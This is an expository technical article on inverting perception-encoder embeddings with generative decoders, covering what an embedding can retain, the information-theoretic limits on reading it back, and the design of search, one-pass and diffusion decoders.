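# Generative inversion as a test of what perception encoders retain

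## Perception encoders, embeddings and the idea of inverting them

A perception encoder is a neural network that turns an image, a sound or another sensor signal into numbers for other software to use. The numbers for one input are its embedding. A face-recognition system, for example, compares the embeddings of two photographs rather than the photographs themselves. After training, engineers usually freeze the encoder, meaning that its weights no longer change, and can then use it in many products. "Perception encoder" is a generic term, but Meta also uses it as the name of a family of vision models, which *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced.

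Inversion runs this process backwards. A second program, the decoder, takes only the embedding and tries to rebuild the original photograph or recording, or at least one that the encoder would map to the same numbers. In generative inversion, the decoder is a generative model, which fills in whatever the embedding leaves open with what is typical of images or sounds. This matters because designers have often assumed that an embedding no longer holds a recognisable face, a readable sign or the look of a particular room. If a decoder correctly reconstructs such a detail and could not have guessed it, the embedding still contained it.

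### Where embeddings go

Search is the most familiar use of embeddings. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* describes a feature that finds landmarks in a user's photo library. A model on the phone decides whether part of a photo probably shows a landmark, then computes an embedding of that part, which Apple calls "a low-fidelity mathematical representation". The phone encrypts the embedding and sends it to a server, which compares it with a worldwide index of landmark embeddings too large to fit on the device. According to Apple's technical account, the phone rounds each number in the embedding to 8-bit precision before encrypting it, to save bandwidth and computation, and the server computes the similarity scores on the encrypted numbers without ever holding the key. The encryption matters because anyone who could read the embedding could match it to the nearest landmark in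 the index and learn where the photo was taken, without reconstructing the image.

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a face-matching system built at Google that reduces a cropped face to an embedding of 128 numbers. The system treats two photographs as the same person if the squared distance between their embeddings falls below a threshold. An operator therefore has to store embeddings of everyone the system should recognise, which makes the database an obvious target for theft.

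Vision-language models are language models that also accept images, which they receive as embeddings and process much like words. In LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, a frozen image encoder called CLIP produces a set of vectors for each picture. A trained matrix converts each one to the same width as the vectors that represent words, and the language model processes both kinds together. The language model receives information about the picture only through those converted vectors.

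*Now Playing* (Agüera y Arcas, Gfeller and colleagues, 2017) describes a phone feature in which a small music detector runs continuously on a low-power chip and wakes the main processor only when it detects music. A recogniser then encodes a few seconds of audio as a compact fingerprint and compares it with the stored fingerprints of tens of thousands of songs. All of this happens on the phone. A designer could as easily send such codes elsewhere, and it would then become important to know what a recipient could reconstruct from them.

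### What each training objective rewards

An encoder's training objective is the score it is trained to improve. Most encoders in use are trained with one of four kinds of objective, and each kind gave a different reason to expect a loss of detail.

Classification is the oldest of the four. Training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the labels of the training images. This rewards the network for keeping information that separates the classes, but doesn't directly penalise it for keeping other information. Recording the colour of the sofa behind a dog doesn't help the network output "dog", for example, but the network may still record it. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) wrote in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* that researchers expected such networks "to discard information irrelevant for the task", but the training objective doesn't directly require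 this.

Image-text contrast replaces the fixed labels with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP in this way on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder each process a batch of $N$ pairs, and the training pushes up the similarity of the $N$ true pairs while pushing down that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, multiplied by a learned scale, the loss to be minimised is

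$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term concerns picking the right text for each image, and the second concerns picking the right image for each text. With a batch of 32,768 pairs the choice is hard, so the encoder has to keep whatever helps distinguish one caption's picture from thousands of others. Captions sometimes mention shop names and cities, and Radford and colleagues noticed during development that CLIP had begun to read text in images and recognise many places, although neither was a stated aim of the training. People came to think of CLIP embeddings as holding little more than the gist because captions mostly describe the subject of a picture in general terms.

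Self-supervision needs no labels or captions. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) presents SimCLR, in which the training program makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The network must produce matching outputs for the two copies and different outputs for different pictures. This objective penalises keeping detail, since an output that records the colour distortion will match its partner less well. A later approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, trains the network to predict the embedding of one part of the data from the embedding of another. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), the reason is that predicting pixels forces a model to use capacity on texture and lighting, whereas predicting embeddings lets it drop whatever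 is unpredictable.

Face matching goes furthest in naming what should vanish. Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet on triplets made up of an anchor photo $a$, another photo $p$ of the same person and a photo $n$ of someone else, with the requirement

$$\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2+\alpha<\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $\alpha$ a safety margin, which they set at 0.2. Photos of one person should lie close together whatever the pose or lighting. Identity is then the one thing the embedding is bound to keep, and a privacy claim about lost faces would make no sense for this encoder. As for pose and lighting, the loss falls to zero as soon as the margin holds. Schroff and colleagues counted it as an advantage that photos of one person need not collapse to a single point, and the room this leaves is room in which pose or lighting can survive.

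Experiments can measure how far a training objective removes the information it penalises, and SimCLR is a useful example. Its network ends in a small block called the projection head, which feeds the loss during training and which users discard afterwards. The SimCLR researchers added rotation and noise to the usual image alterations, so that training penalised encoding either, and then trained small classifiers to detect what had been done to an image.

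| What the classifier had to detect | Chance | Before the projection head | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy image | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

Almost all information about rotation was gone from the final output, but much of it remained one layer earlier, in the part of the network that people keep and reuse. *Substance or Style* (2023) found the same pattern in a SimCLR network. It also found that a linear classifier missed some details of the alterations in the final layer, while a two-layer network extracted them, improving accuracy on the fine-grained version of the task by 10.66%. The information one can recover from an embedding therefore depends on the layer and the capacity of the classifier, as well as on the training objective.

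The choice of layer also matters in large modern encoders. Bolya and colleagues trained an encoder with image-text contrast alone and found features suited to reading documents, estimating depth and tracking objects in the middle of the network, with the layer varying by task. Anyone testing a deployed system must first establish which tensor another party can read. That tensor is the exposed representation, and results for the layer before or after it may not carry over.

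### Token grids and pooled embeddings

Embeddings come in two main shapes. A token grid is a set of vectors, one for each patch of an image or slice of time, so it records where things are. A pooled embedding is a single vector for the whole input. Vision-language models usually take the grid as input, while search indexes and face databases usually store the single vector.

CLIP's grid of patch vectors contains far more numbers than its pooled embedding. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 in total. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* that the base-size CLIP encoder maps such an image to a 14 by 14 grid of vectors with 768 numbers each, and 14 × 14 × 768 is also 150,528. Each patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 colour values, which the encoder replaces with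 768 numbers. The same model's pooled embedding has 512 numbers, or one for every 294 values in the image.

Many systems sit between these extremes. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. Gemma 3 then averages these in blocks of sixteen, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. The result is still a grid, though a coarser one, and fine print that spans a single patch may survive in the 4,096 vectors but blur in the 256.

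Audio embeddings vary even more in size. Glytsos and McFee (2026), in *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, compared encoders on five-second music clips. CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, can summarise a whole clip in 512 numbers. EnCodec, which is trained to reproduce the waveform, produces 750 vectors of 128 numbers each, or 96,000 numbers in all. CLAP produces five times as many numbers when it processes the clip one second at a time, so even the shape of an embedding can depend on how an engineer chooses to use the encoder.

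These counts limit what an encoder's output can hold but don't show what it retains. A grid as large as the image has room for the image, but an encoder can still map two different images to nearly the same grid. A small embedding can hold more of what people care about than its size suggests. A FaceNet embedding takes up 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits, and 33 bits are enough to give every living person a separate number. A line of 60 characters needs fewer than 500 bits even without compression. In general, a photograph can't be reproduced exactly from 512 numbers. Those numbers have room for the name on a badge in the photograph many times over, but finding out whether the name is there requires an experiment.

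### From feature visualisation to privacy attack

Such experiments began as an attempt to understand computer vision. Researchers had already rebuilt images from hand-designed descriptors such as HOG and SIFT, which summarise the directions of edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, extended the idea to deep networks. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until the network's output for the new image matched its output for the original. They wanted to test the "common hypothesis" that representations collapse irrelevant differences such as lighting and viewpoint. Several layers of the classifier they studied retained photographically accurate information, though deeper layers allowed more variation. Inverting the last layers produced several different pictures that were practically equivalent to the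 network.

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a second network, which they trained on pairs of images and features to produce the image in one pass. Reconstruction took about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 6 seconds for the search. Earlier reconstructions from the deepest layers had lost colour and position, but the trained decoder recovered an image's colours and rough outlines from those layers, and even from the classifier's final list of class probabilities. Both methods used the same kind of features, so the improvement came from the way they were read.

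The classifier had still lost a good deal of information about the image, though less than previously expected. When Dosovitskiy and Brox let the encoder's weights adapt to the reconstruction task, the pictures from deep layers became much better. They used the difference to estimate how much information training for classification had removed.

Researchers still use inversion to interpret encoders. Allakhverdov and colleagues, for example, rank encoders by how well a decoder can rebuild images from their grids. But the same methods work just as well for someone who has obtained an embedding without permission. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) considers an attacker who breaks into a database of unprotected face embeddings, turns one back into a face and presents that face to the recognition system. According to the paper, earlier attacks of this kind succeeded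 more than 90% of the time. Text embeddings raise the same concern. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested commercial ones in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* because many systems store them in place of the documents.

Interpreting an encoder and attacking it use the same methods but have different criteria for success. Someone interpreting an encoder has to know whether a detail came from the embedding or from the decoder, so Mahendran and Vedaldi built only very general assumptions about natural images into their search. An attacker trying to recover a face doesn't need to know where each detail came from, and will use the strongest generative model available as long as the face is right. Glytsos and McFee address both uses. They compare encoders on equal terms using a powerful pretrained music generator, and they present the results as a caution to anyone who shares embeddings because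 licences forbid sharing the recordings.

### Two meanings of "model inversion"

"Model inversion" can mean rebuilding an input from its embedding, as in the work on face databases above, but more often it means extracting training data from a model's weights. *Model Inversion Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in the second sense. The attacker has a trained model, a question and the correct answer, such as a person's name, and searches for an image that makes the model give that answer. The attacker does not have an embedding of the private photograph. *LeakyCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its task "CLIP inversion", but its attack belongs to the same family because it starts from CLIP's weights and the exact caption of a training image and tries to produce that image.

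Extraction and embedding inversion put different people at risk. Extraction threatens people whose pictures were in the training set, and it works only to the extent that the model has memorised those pictures. Anyone whose picture passes through the encoder after training is exposed to embedding inversion, even if the encoder has never processed a picture of them before. Deleting a photograph from the training data before training protects it against extraction, but does nothing for the embedding of a photograph that a user uploads next year. Encrypting the stored embeddings helps that user, but does not make it harder to extract training pictures from the model's weights.

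## What a reconstruction proves and what a failed one does not

An encoder $f$ turns an input $x$ into an embedding $z=f(x)$. Many different inputs can produce the same $z$ or one very close to it, so an embedding rarely identifies a single input. The complete answer to an inversion problem is therefore $p(x\mid z)$, the probability of every possible input given the embedding. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $p(z\mid x)\,p(x)$. For an encoder without randomness, the first factor is 1 for inputs that produce $z$ and 0 for all others. The second factor is how common each input is in the world. A decoder's generative prior approximates this second factor, and uses it to rank the inputs that produce $z$.

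Dosovitskiy and Brox described the ideal answer as the distribution of natural images that could have produced the features, but they computed only its average. A decoder that minimises squared pixel error learns to output this weighted average. The average is blurred wherever these images differ, so the blur roughly indicates which details the features do not determine.

### Inputs that share an embedding

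The inputs that produce one embedding form an equivalence class, because no system that reads only the embedding can tell them apart. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, defined the class in an exact form, $f(x')=f(x)$, and in a relaxed form that allows a small relative difference $\delta$:

$$\frac{\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\le\delta.$$

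They found members of the class with Mahendran and Vedaldi's method of search, which rarely reaches exact equality, hence the relaxed form.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of search to test whether people and networks ignore the same differences. They adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer, then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. For the last layers of ten vision networks, many of the images looked like noise and people did little better than chance, although each network still assigned the images to their original classes.

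A photograph of a dog and a field of static can have almost the same embedding. The embedding may still retain the dog, because static is extremely rare among the images that people give to an encoder. A decoder with a reasonable prior would give the static almost no weight and might still recover a dog of the right colour. The search method also affects which of the images that share an embedding are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that a search without gradients found images much further from the original than a gradient-based search did. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), images generated to match late layers become recognisable when they have to match several networks at once, so the quirks of single networks explain part of why such images otherwise look strange.

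In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) sampled only the plausible images among those that share an embedding. They first trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code detailed enough to reconstruct it. A second, invertible network converts that code into a remainder $v$, which holds whatever the embedding $z$ leaves out and follows a standard normal distribution. To invert an embedding, the program keeps $z$ fixed, samples a new $v$, runs the second network backwards to get a code, and decodes that code into an image. Over many samples, the images share the information that $z$ retains and vary in what the encoder discarded.

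When the method was applied to FaceNet, with 250 draws for each of 100 photographs, variation grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in the deeper layers. Glasses stayed in place throughout, which surprised the researchers.

A feature that stays constant across samples from one embedding is evidence of what that embedding retains only if the feature changes when the embedding changes. Every sampled face has two eyes, for example, whichever embedding it came from. Glasses are better evidence, because a picture's FaceNet embedding moved a long way when Rombach and colleagues edited the glasses in it. Variation can also mislead, since a badly trained sampler may vary something that the embedding fixes. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, guarded against this by passing their generated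 images back through the encoder. With the DINO encoder, the nearest match was almost always the embedding they had started from. This check catches samples that contradict the embedding, but a sampler could pass it and still leave out part of the class of images that share the embedding.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose $A$ is a detail of interest, such as the name on a badge, $X$ is the photograph, $Z$ its embedding and $\hat A$ the decoder's answer. Each step depends on the earlier ones only through the step just before it, which gives the chain $A\to X\to Z\to\hat A$. The data processing inequality then states that

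$$I(A;\hat A)\le I(A;Z)\le I(A;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about the badge but can never add any.

The left-hand part makes a successful reconstruction count as proof. If the decoder's answers track the true names, the embedding must contain at least as much information about the names as the answers do. The argument requires photographs the decoder did not see in training. Otherwise the decoder could use a hint from the embedding to recall a name from its own weights, which would break the chain.

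Accuracy alone doesn't show that the encoder retained a detail. A decoder that always paints the sky blue is usually right, but its answer carries no information about the image because it never changes.

A reconstruction is harder to interpret when the rest of the picture makes a detail predictable. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders to reconstruct colour images from features computed on greyscale images. Grass, trees and sky often came out in the right colours, while some people stayed grey and a few objects came out the wrong colour. The features carry statistical information about colour, because the texture of grass makes green likely, but they contain no measurement of a particular lawn's colour. A lawn painted blue would probably come back green. The cleanest test therefore uses a detail that nothing else in the picture predicts.

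A failed reconstruction proves much less. It shows that $I(A;\hat A)$ is small, but $I(A;Z)$ could still be anything up to $I(A;X)$. The decoder may have had too few training examples, an unsuitable design or too little computing time. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search failed to recover colour from a classifier's deepest layers, but a trained decoder recovered it within a year, which showed that those layers had not discarded it.

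Proving that information is absent takes an argument about the encoder. For example, a 1,024-bit embedding can't hold 2,000 bits of information. If two inputs have exactly equal embeddings, that also proves the encoder lost information, but only the difference between those two inputs. Embeddings that match only within $\delta$ are weaker evidence, because a small numerical difference may still carry a readable signal.

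### How many bits a correct reading implies

A random code is a good test detail because no prior can predict it. Suppose each test image shows a five-character code drawn at random from 36 symbols, the letters and digits. There are $M=36^5=60{,}466{,}176$ possible codes, so the code $C$ carries $\log_2 M=25.85$ bits. Suppose also that a decoder reads it exactly right 7 times in 8, an error rate of $e=1/8$. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty about the code can remain once the embedding is known:

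$$H(C\mid Z)\le h(e)+e\log_2(M-1),$$

$$h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

The two terms measure what someone who has the decoder's answer would still need to learn. The first is whether the answer is right, which takes at most $h(1/8)=0.54$ bits. The second is which other code is correct when the answer is wrong. This takes up to 25.85 bits but is needed only one time in eight, so it adds at most 3.23 bits on average. At most 3.77 bits of uncertainty remain, so the embedding holds at least $25.85-3.77\approx 22.1$ bits about the code.

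The calculation assumes that all codes are equally likely, that they can't be inferred from the training data or the rest of the image, and that the decoder gives one answer per image. The result is an average over codes. It is conservative because Fano's inequality uses only the rate of exact matches, and a decoder that gets four of five characters right has still recovered most of the code.

The bound requires the true long-run error rate, which a small test can only estimate roughly. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, recovered 42 of 48 unseen five-character codes from one model's visual tokens, which is also 7 in 8. With 48 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to about 75%. At that rate, the bound for codes drawn from 36 symbols is 18.6 bits.

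The same formula shows why a failed reconstruction is uninformative. Zhou and colleagues' attack recovered none of the 48 codes from three other models. A success rate of zero gives a lower bound of practically zero bits on the information retained, and every embedding satisfies that bound, including one that holds the whole code.

### Retained, accessible and used

Saying that an embedding "contains" a detail conflates three claims. An embedding $Z$ retains a detail $A$ if $Z$ carries any information about $A$ ($I(A;Z)>0$). The detail is accessible to a particular reader if that reader can extract it. A downstream system uses the detail if changing it in the embedding would change the system's output.

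*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives accessibility a mathematical form. Its example is an intercepted message in cipher, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans and is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. For a family of readers $\mathcal V$, such as all linear classifiers, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to A)=H_{\mathcal V}(A)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Z).$$

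Here $H_{\mathcal V}(A)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any reader in the family can reach without the embedding, and $H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Z)$ is the lowest with it. If the family is unrestricted, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If it is restricted, computation can increase the amount of usable information, as decryption does. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The data processing inequality therefore still holds for mutual information, although the 2020 paper describes the increase as invalidating it.

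In one experiment on vision-language models, an encoder retained information that linear probes mostly failed to read from it. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, trained linear probes to recognise 708 kinds of object in greyscale pictures. Accuracy at the best layer was 64.4% on the original CLIP encoder, but only 7.0% on the further-trained version of that encoder inside the model mPLUG-Owl. Probes further along, in the language model, recovered an accuracy of 57.5%. Accuracy did not recover with blank images, so the signal came from the pictures.

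Everything the language model receives about the picture passes through the encoder, so by the data processing inequality, the encoder's output must have retained the information that the first probe missed. However, this probe used an average over all image patches, whereas the next component receives the patches separately. The averaging may have removed some of the information, and the rest may have been in a form that no linear probe can recover.

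A model can also fail to use information that a probe can read from its encoder. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) blurred the relevant part of the images for 83 questions where blurring had barely changed one model's answers. Probes on the encoders of six models detected the blur with 72 to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answers changed in only 2 to 11% of cases.

### Inversion compared with probes

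To probe for an attribute, a researcher must name it in advance, collect labelled examples and train a small classifier, whose accuracy can then be compared with chance. Inversion needs no attribute labels and can reveal attributes that nobody had thought to name, such as glasses in the case of FaceNet. Bordes and colleagues compared samples generated from representations before and after a self-supervised network's projection head, and could see that the head drops context which the earlier layers keep. Probing for the same difference would have required a separate set of labels for each kind of context.

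Probes are better than reconstructions at finding faint signals. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders for traces of how a photograph was taken or processed. On some encoders trained with image-text contrast, linear probes identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy, though people often can't see these differences. On many of these encoders, probes also picked the camera's manufacturer from nine with over 25% accuracy, against 11% for chance, with 95% of the picture masked. A reconstruction could easily miss all of this, because a decoder trained on pixel error gains almost nothing by reproducing compression marks, and a person comparing two pictures would not notice if they were missing.

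Such traces survive because they help with the training task. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that web photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. They then recompressed a set of training images to control how closely the JPEG settings matched the class labels. When the settings were unrelated to the labels, the trained network's features predicted the settings at close to chance. As the relation grew stronger, the features became better at predicting both the settings and the camera's make.

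Probes, like decoders, can exploit correlations. Chen and colleagues also trained probes to name an object's usual colour from greyscale pictures. On kinds of object absent from their training data, the probes were right 40 to 44% of the time, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour. A probe gets a banana's colour right much as a decoder colours grass green, by relying on the correlation between object and colour. The two methods work well in sequence, because inversion can suggest an attribute and a probe with labelled examples can then measure how reliably the embedding carries it.

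### Readout representation

*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) proposes defining what a pattern of network activity represents by what can be recovered from it, rather than by the input that caused it, as is usual. Under this definition, a pattern $h$ represents a signal $s$ if $\pi(h)=s$ for a chosen readout procedure $\pi$. Many patterns can then represent one input, and the input's "representation size" is how far its features can move before the readout fails.

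They read out $h$ by searching for an image whose features match it. They added noise to the features of the image classifier VGG19 and measured distance as one minus the correlation. In the lower layers, features at a distance of 0.7 from the original still gave images within 0.1 of the source. Noise can't add information about the image, so these recoveries show that the lower layers hold that information very redundantly.

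The definition is less secure, because it makes what a layer represents depend on the readout method as well as the layer. The deepest layers of a classifier would represent colour under Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder but not under Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. Onoo and colleagues chose search because they assumed it would retrieve any input-level information present in the features. The earlier results count against that assumption, although the newer search is stronger.

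Their finding on noise images raises the same doubt. Images of random pixels had a representation size of zero at every layer of VGG19, and the researchers connect this to how well the network has learned an input. But the first layer outputs 64 numbers for every pixel position, where the image has three, so it has ample room for the noise. The search may have failed because it used an image model that favours natural-looking pictures.

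The definition also has no test for guessing. If a readout invents a detail that happens to be correct, the features count as representing it. Onoo and colleagues exclude readouts that return the same answer for every input, but they require only that the readout be right about two inputs with different signals. A readout could meet that requirement and guess the rest. Their definition therefore describes what one readout can access. Showing that the embedding retained a detail still requires comparing the readout's output with what it would produce without the embedding.

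## How inversion decoders work

Most inversion decoders are one of four types: searches over possible inputs, networks that reconstruct the input in one pass, diffusion models trained to accept the embedding, and existing diffusion models steered towards the embedding. When several inputs share an embedding, the types differ in which one they produce.

Suppose an encoder records the shape of a toy block but not its colour. Half of all blocks are red, with RGB value $(1,0,0)$, and half are blue, with RGB value $(0,0,1)$. A red cube and a blue cube then have the same embedding $z$, so no decoder can recover the colour. The colour a decoder outputs depends on its loss and its prior.

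### Searching for an input

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search looks for the image $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{\lVert f(x)-z\rVert^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}+\lambda R(x).$$

The first term measures how far the candidate's embedding is from the target. The second, the regulariser, penalises images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The program starts from random noise and takes several hundred small steps, using the gradient at each step to find the change to each pixel that would reduce the total fastest.

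Without the regulariser, the search tends to return something like static whose embedding matches the target almost perfectly. A simplified encoder, $f(x)=Wx$, shows why. It maps 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers. The gradient of $\lVert Wx-z\rVert^2$ is $2W^\top(Wx-z)$, which is always a weighted sum of the 512 rows of $W$, so the search can change the image in at most 512 independent directions. The part of the starting noise that lies in the other 150,016 directions never changes, and it dominates the final picture. In a real encoder, the available directions shift as the image changes, but each step is still limited to at most 512 of them.

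A second cause of the noise is that real encoders react strongly to faint, fine-grained patterns that people barely notice. This sensitivity is also why tiny pixel changes can fool a classifier. Adding such patterns quickly reduces the distance to the target embedding, so an unconstrained search finds them early. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), searches for images that match the embedding of a text prompt gave mostly noise with ordinary CLIP models, but recognisable content with CLIP models trained to resist small pixel changes.

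A common regulariser is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x)=\sum_{i,j}\left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right]^{\beta/2}.$$

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta=1$ left isolated spikes in the picture. Setting $\beta=2$ removed the spikes but washed out the edges. They added a second penalty that keeps pixel values within a normal range. Neither penalty uses any information about what objects look like.

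*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) instead changes how the search represents the image. It builds the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame up to the full 224 by 224 grid, and adjusts all the layers at once. Changing a coarse layer alters a large area smoothly, so the search no longer relies on fine patterns alone. The method also randomly shifts the image and adds noise before each comparison, which makes fragile patterns less useful. It produced coherent images from CLIP embeddings in 100 steps, which took seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Reconstructions from embeddings of 512 numbers often kept the subject and style of the source.

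The distance term is the same whatever colour the toy block is, so the colour comes from the starting noise, which the regulariser smooths into something close to grey. The search doesn't favour red or blue, because a generic regulariser contains no information about the colours that blocks come in.

The starting point matters for real encoders too. In *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026) ran a search from three random starts. All three results matched the target features about equally well, but none was closely aligned with the source image. A good match in the embedding is therefore weak evidence of paired fidelity, which is how close a reconstruction is to its own source.

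### One-pass decoders

A one-pass decoder is a network $g$ trained on pairs $(x,z)$ of images and their embeddings to map $z$ back to $x$. In the simplest version, training minimises the average of $\lVert x-g(z)\rVert^2$.

Trained with squared error, this decoder paints the block purple. If it always outputs red, its error is 0 for red blocks and $1^2+1^2=2$ for blue ones, which averages to 1 when the two colours are equally common. If it outputs purple, $(0.5,0,0.5)$, its error is $0.25+0.25=0.5$ every time, half as much, although no block is purple. If 70% of the blocks were red, the best output would be $(0.7,0,0.3)$, a redder purple. The colour is wrong for every block, but its mix of red and blue shows how uncertain the decoder is.

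Allakhverdov and colleagues used this loss to invert modern encoders. Their decoder, trained on 115,000 photographs, passes the token grid through four transformer blocks, then enlarges it step by step to the size of the image. Before decoding, they scale every vector in the grid to length one. This suppresses extreme values but discards the original lengths, so the decoder cannot recover any detail that an encoder stored only in those lengths.

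Dosovitskiy and Brox ran the colour test on a real classifier. They made green and blue copies of a photograph of a red apple and decoded the classifier's final layer for each version. The reconstructions had the right colours, so the classifier had kept the colour, unlike the encoder in the toy example. The colour depended little on the classifier's top five guesses. Most of the information needed for the reconstruction was in the small scores of the other 995 classes.

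The main weakness of squared error is blur, because it punishes a sharp detail in slightly the wrong place more than no detail at all. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, gave the example of black and white stripes. A plain grey image is only half as far from the original as the same stripes shifted by one stripe width. They replaced the loss with a weighted sum of three terms:

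$$L=\lambda_{\text{feat}}L_{\text{feat}}+\lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{img}}L_{\text{img}}.$$

The feature term, now usually called a perceptual loss, compares the two images after a separate network has processed them. That network responds to edges and textures but is little affected by small shifts. Used alone, the feature term produces the same fine-grained artefacts as an unregularised search. The adversarial term counters these artefacts with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real photographs from reconstructions while the decoder learns to produce reconstructions that the discriminator classifies as real. The image term is the old squared error, which Dosovitskiy and Brox kept because it stabilises training.

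The new losses produced sharper images that were less accurate pixel by pixel. Autoencoders trained with squared error alone had a normalised error of 15.3%, compared with 19.8% or 21.5% for the new losses, depending on the comparison network. One comparison network had been trained to ignore colour changes, and the autoencoder trained with it failed to preserve exact colours. The loss can therefore cause a reconstruction to omit a detail that the embedding retains.

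With a strong adversarial term, the decoder has to make the block red or blue, because the real photographs used to train the discriminator contain no purple blocks. The decoder produces only one image per embedding, so it gives the same colour every time and the picture no longer shows any uncertainty. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a comparable error in a Representation Autoencoder, which pairs a frozen encoder with a trained decoder. The system turned a grey Christmas hat red, probably because such hats are usually red.

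### Diffusion decoders conditioned on the embedding

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. In training, the program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when the mixture $x_t$ is almost entirely noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ from the mixture and the step $t$, and in an inversion decoder it also receives the embedding $z$. Its loss is $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z)\rVert^2$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise, usually adding a little fresh noise each time.

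This loss is a squared error as well, but the result is not purple, because the network also receives the partly noised image. Reduce the block's colour to one number $s$, with $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and let $s_t$ be its noisy version. The best estimate of the colour is then

$$\mathbb E[s\mid s_t]=\tanh\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,s_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right).$$

For a noisy value of $s_t=0.5$, the estimate is 0.05, almost exactly purple, when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01. It is 0.61 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, and above 0.99 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9. Early in generation, the network predicts the average. If random noise then shifts the picture slightly towards red, the next estimate is redder, and the process ends at red. Different noise can lead to blue instead. Over many runs, half the blocks are red and half are blue, which correctly represents what $z$ does not determine.

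In 2021, Bordes and colleagues built an early decoder of this kind, the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM). A trained layer first reduces the embedding to 512 numbers. Normalisation layers throughout the network use these numbers to rescale and shift its internal signals, so the embedding influences every stage of the denoising. The researchers also tried adding the embedding to the signal that encodes the current denoising step, and found no difference in the results. They trained a separate RCDM for each representation they studied.

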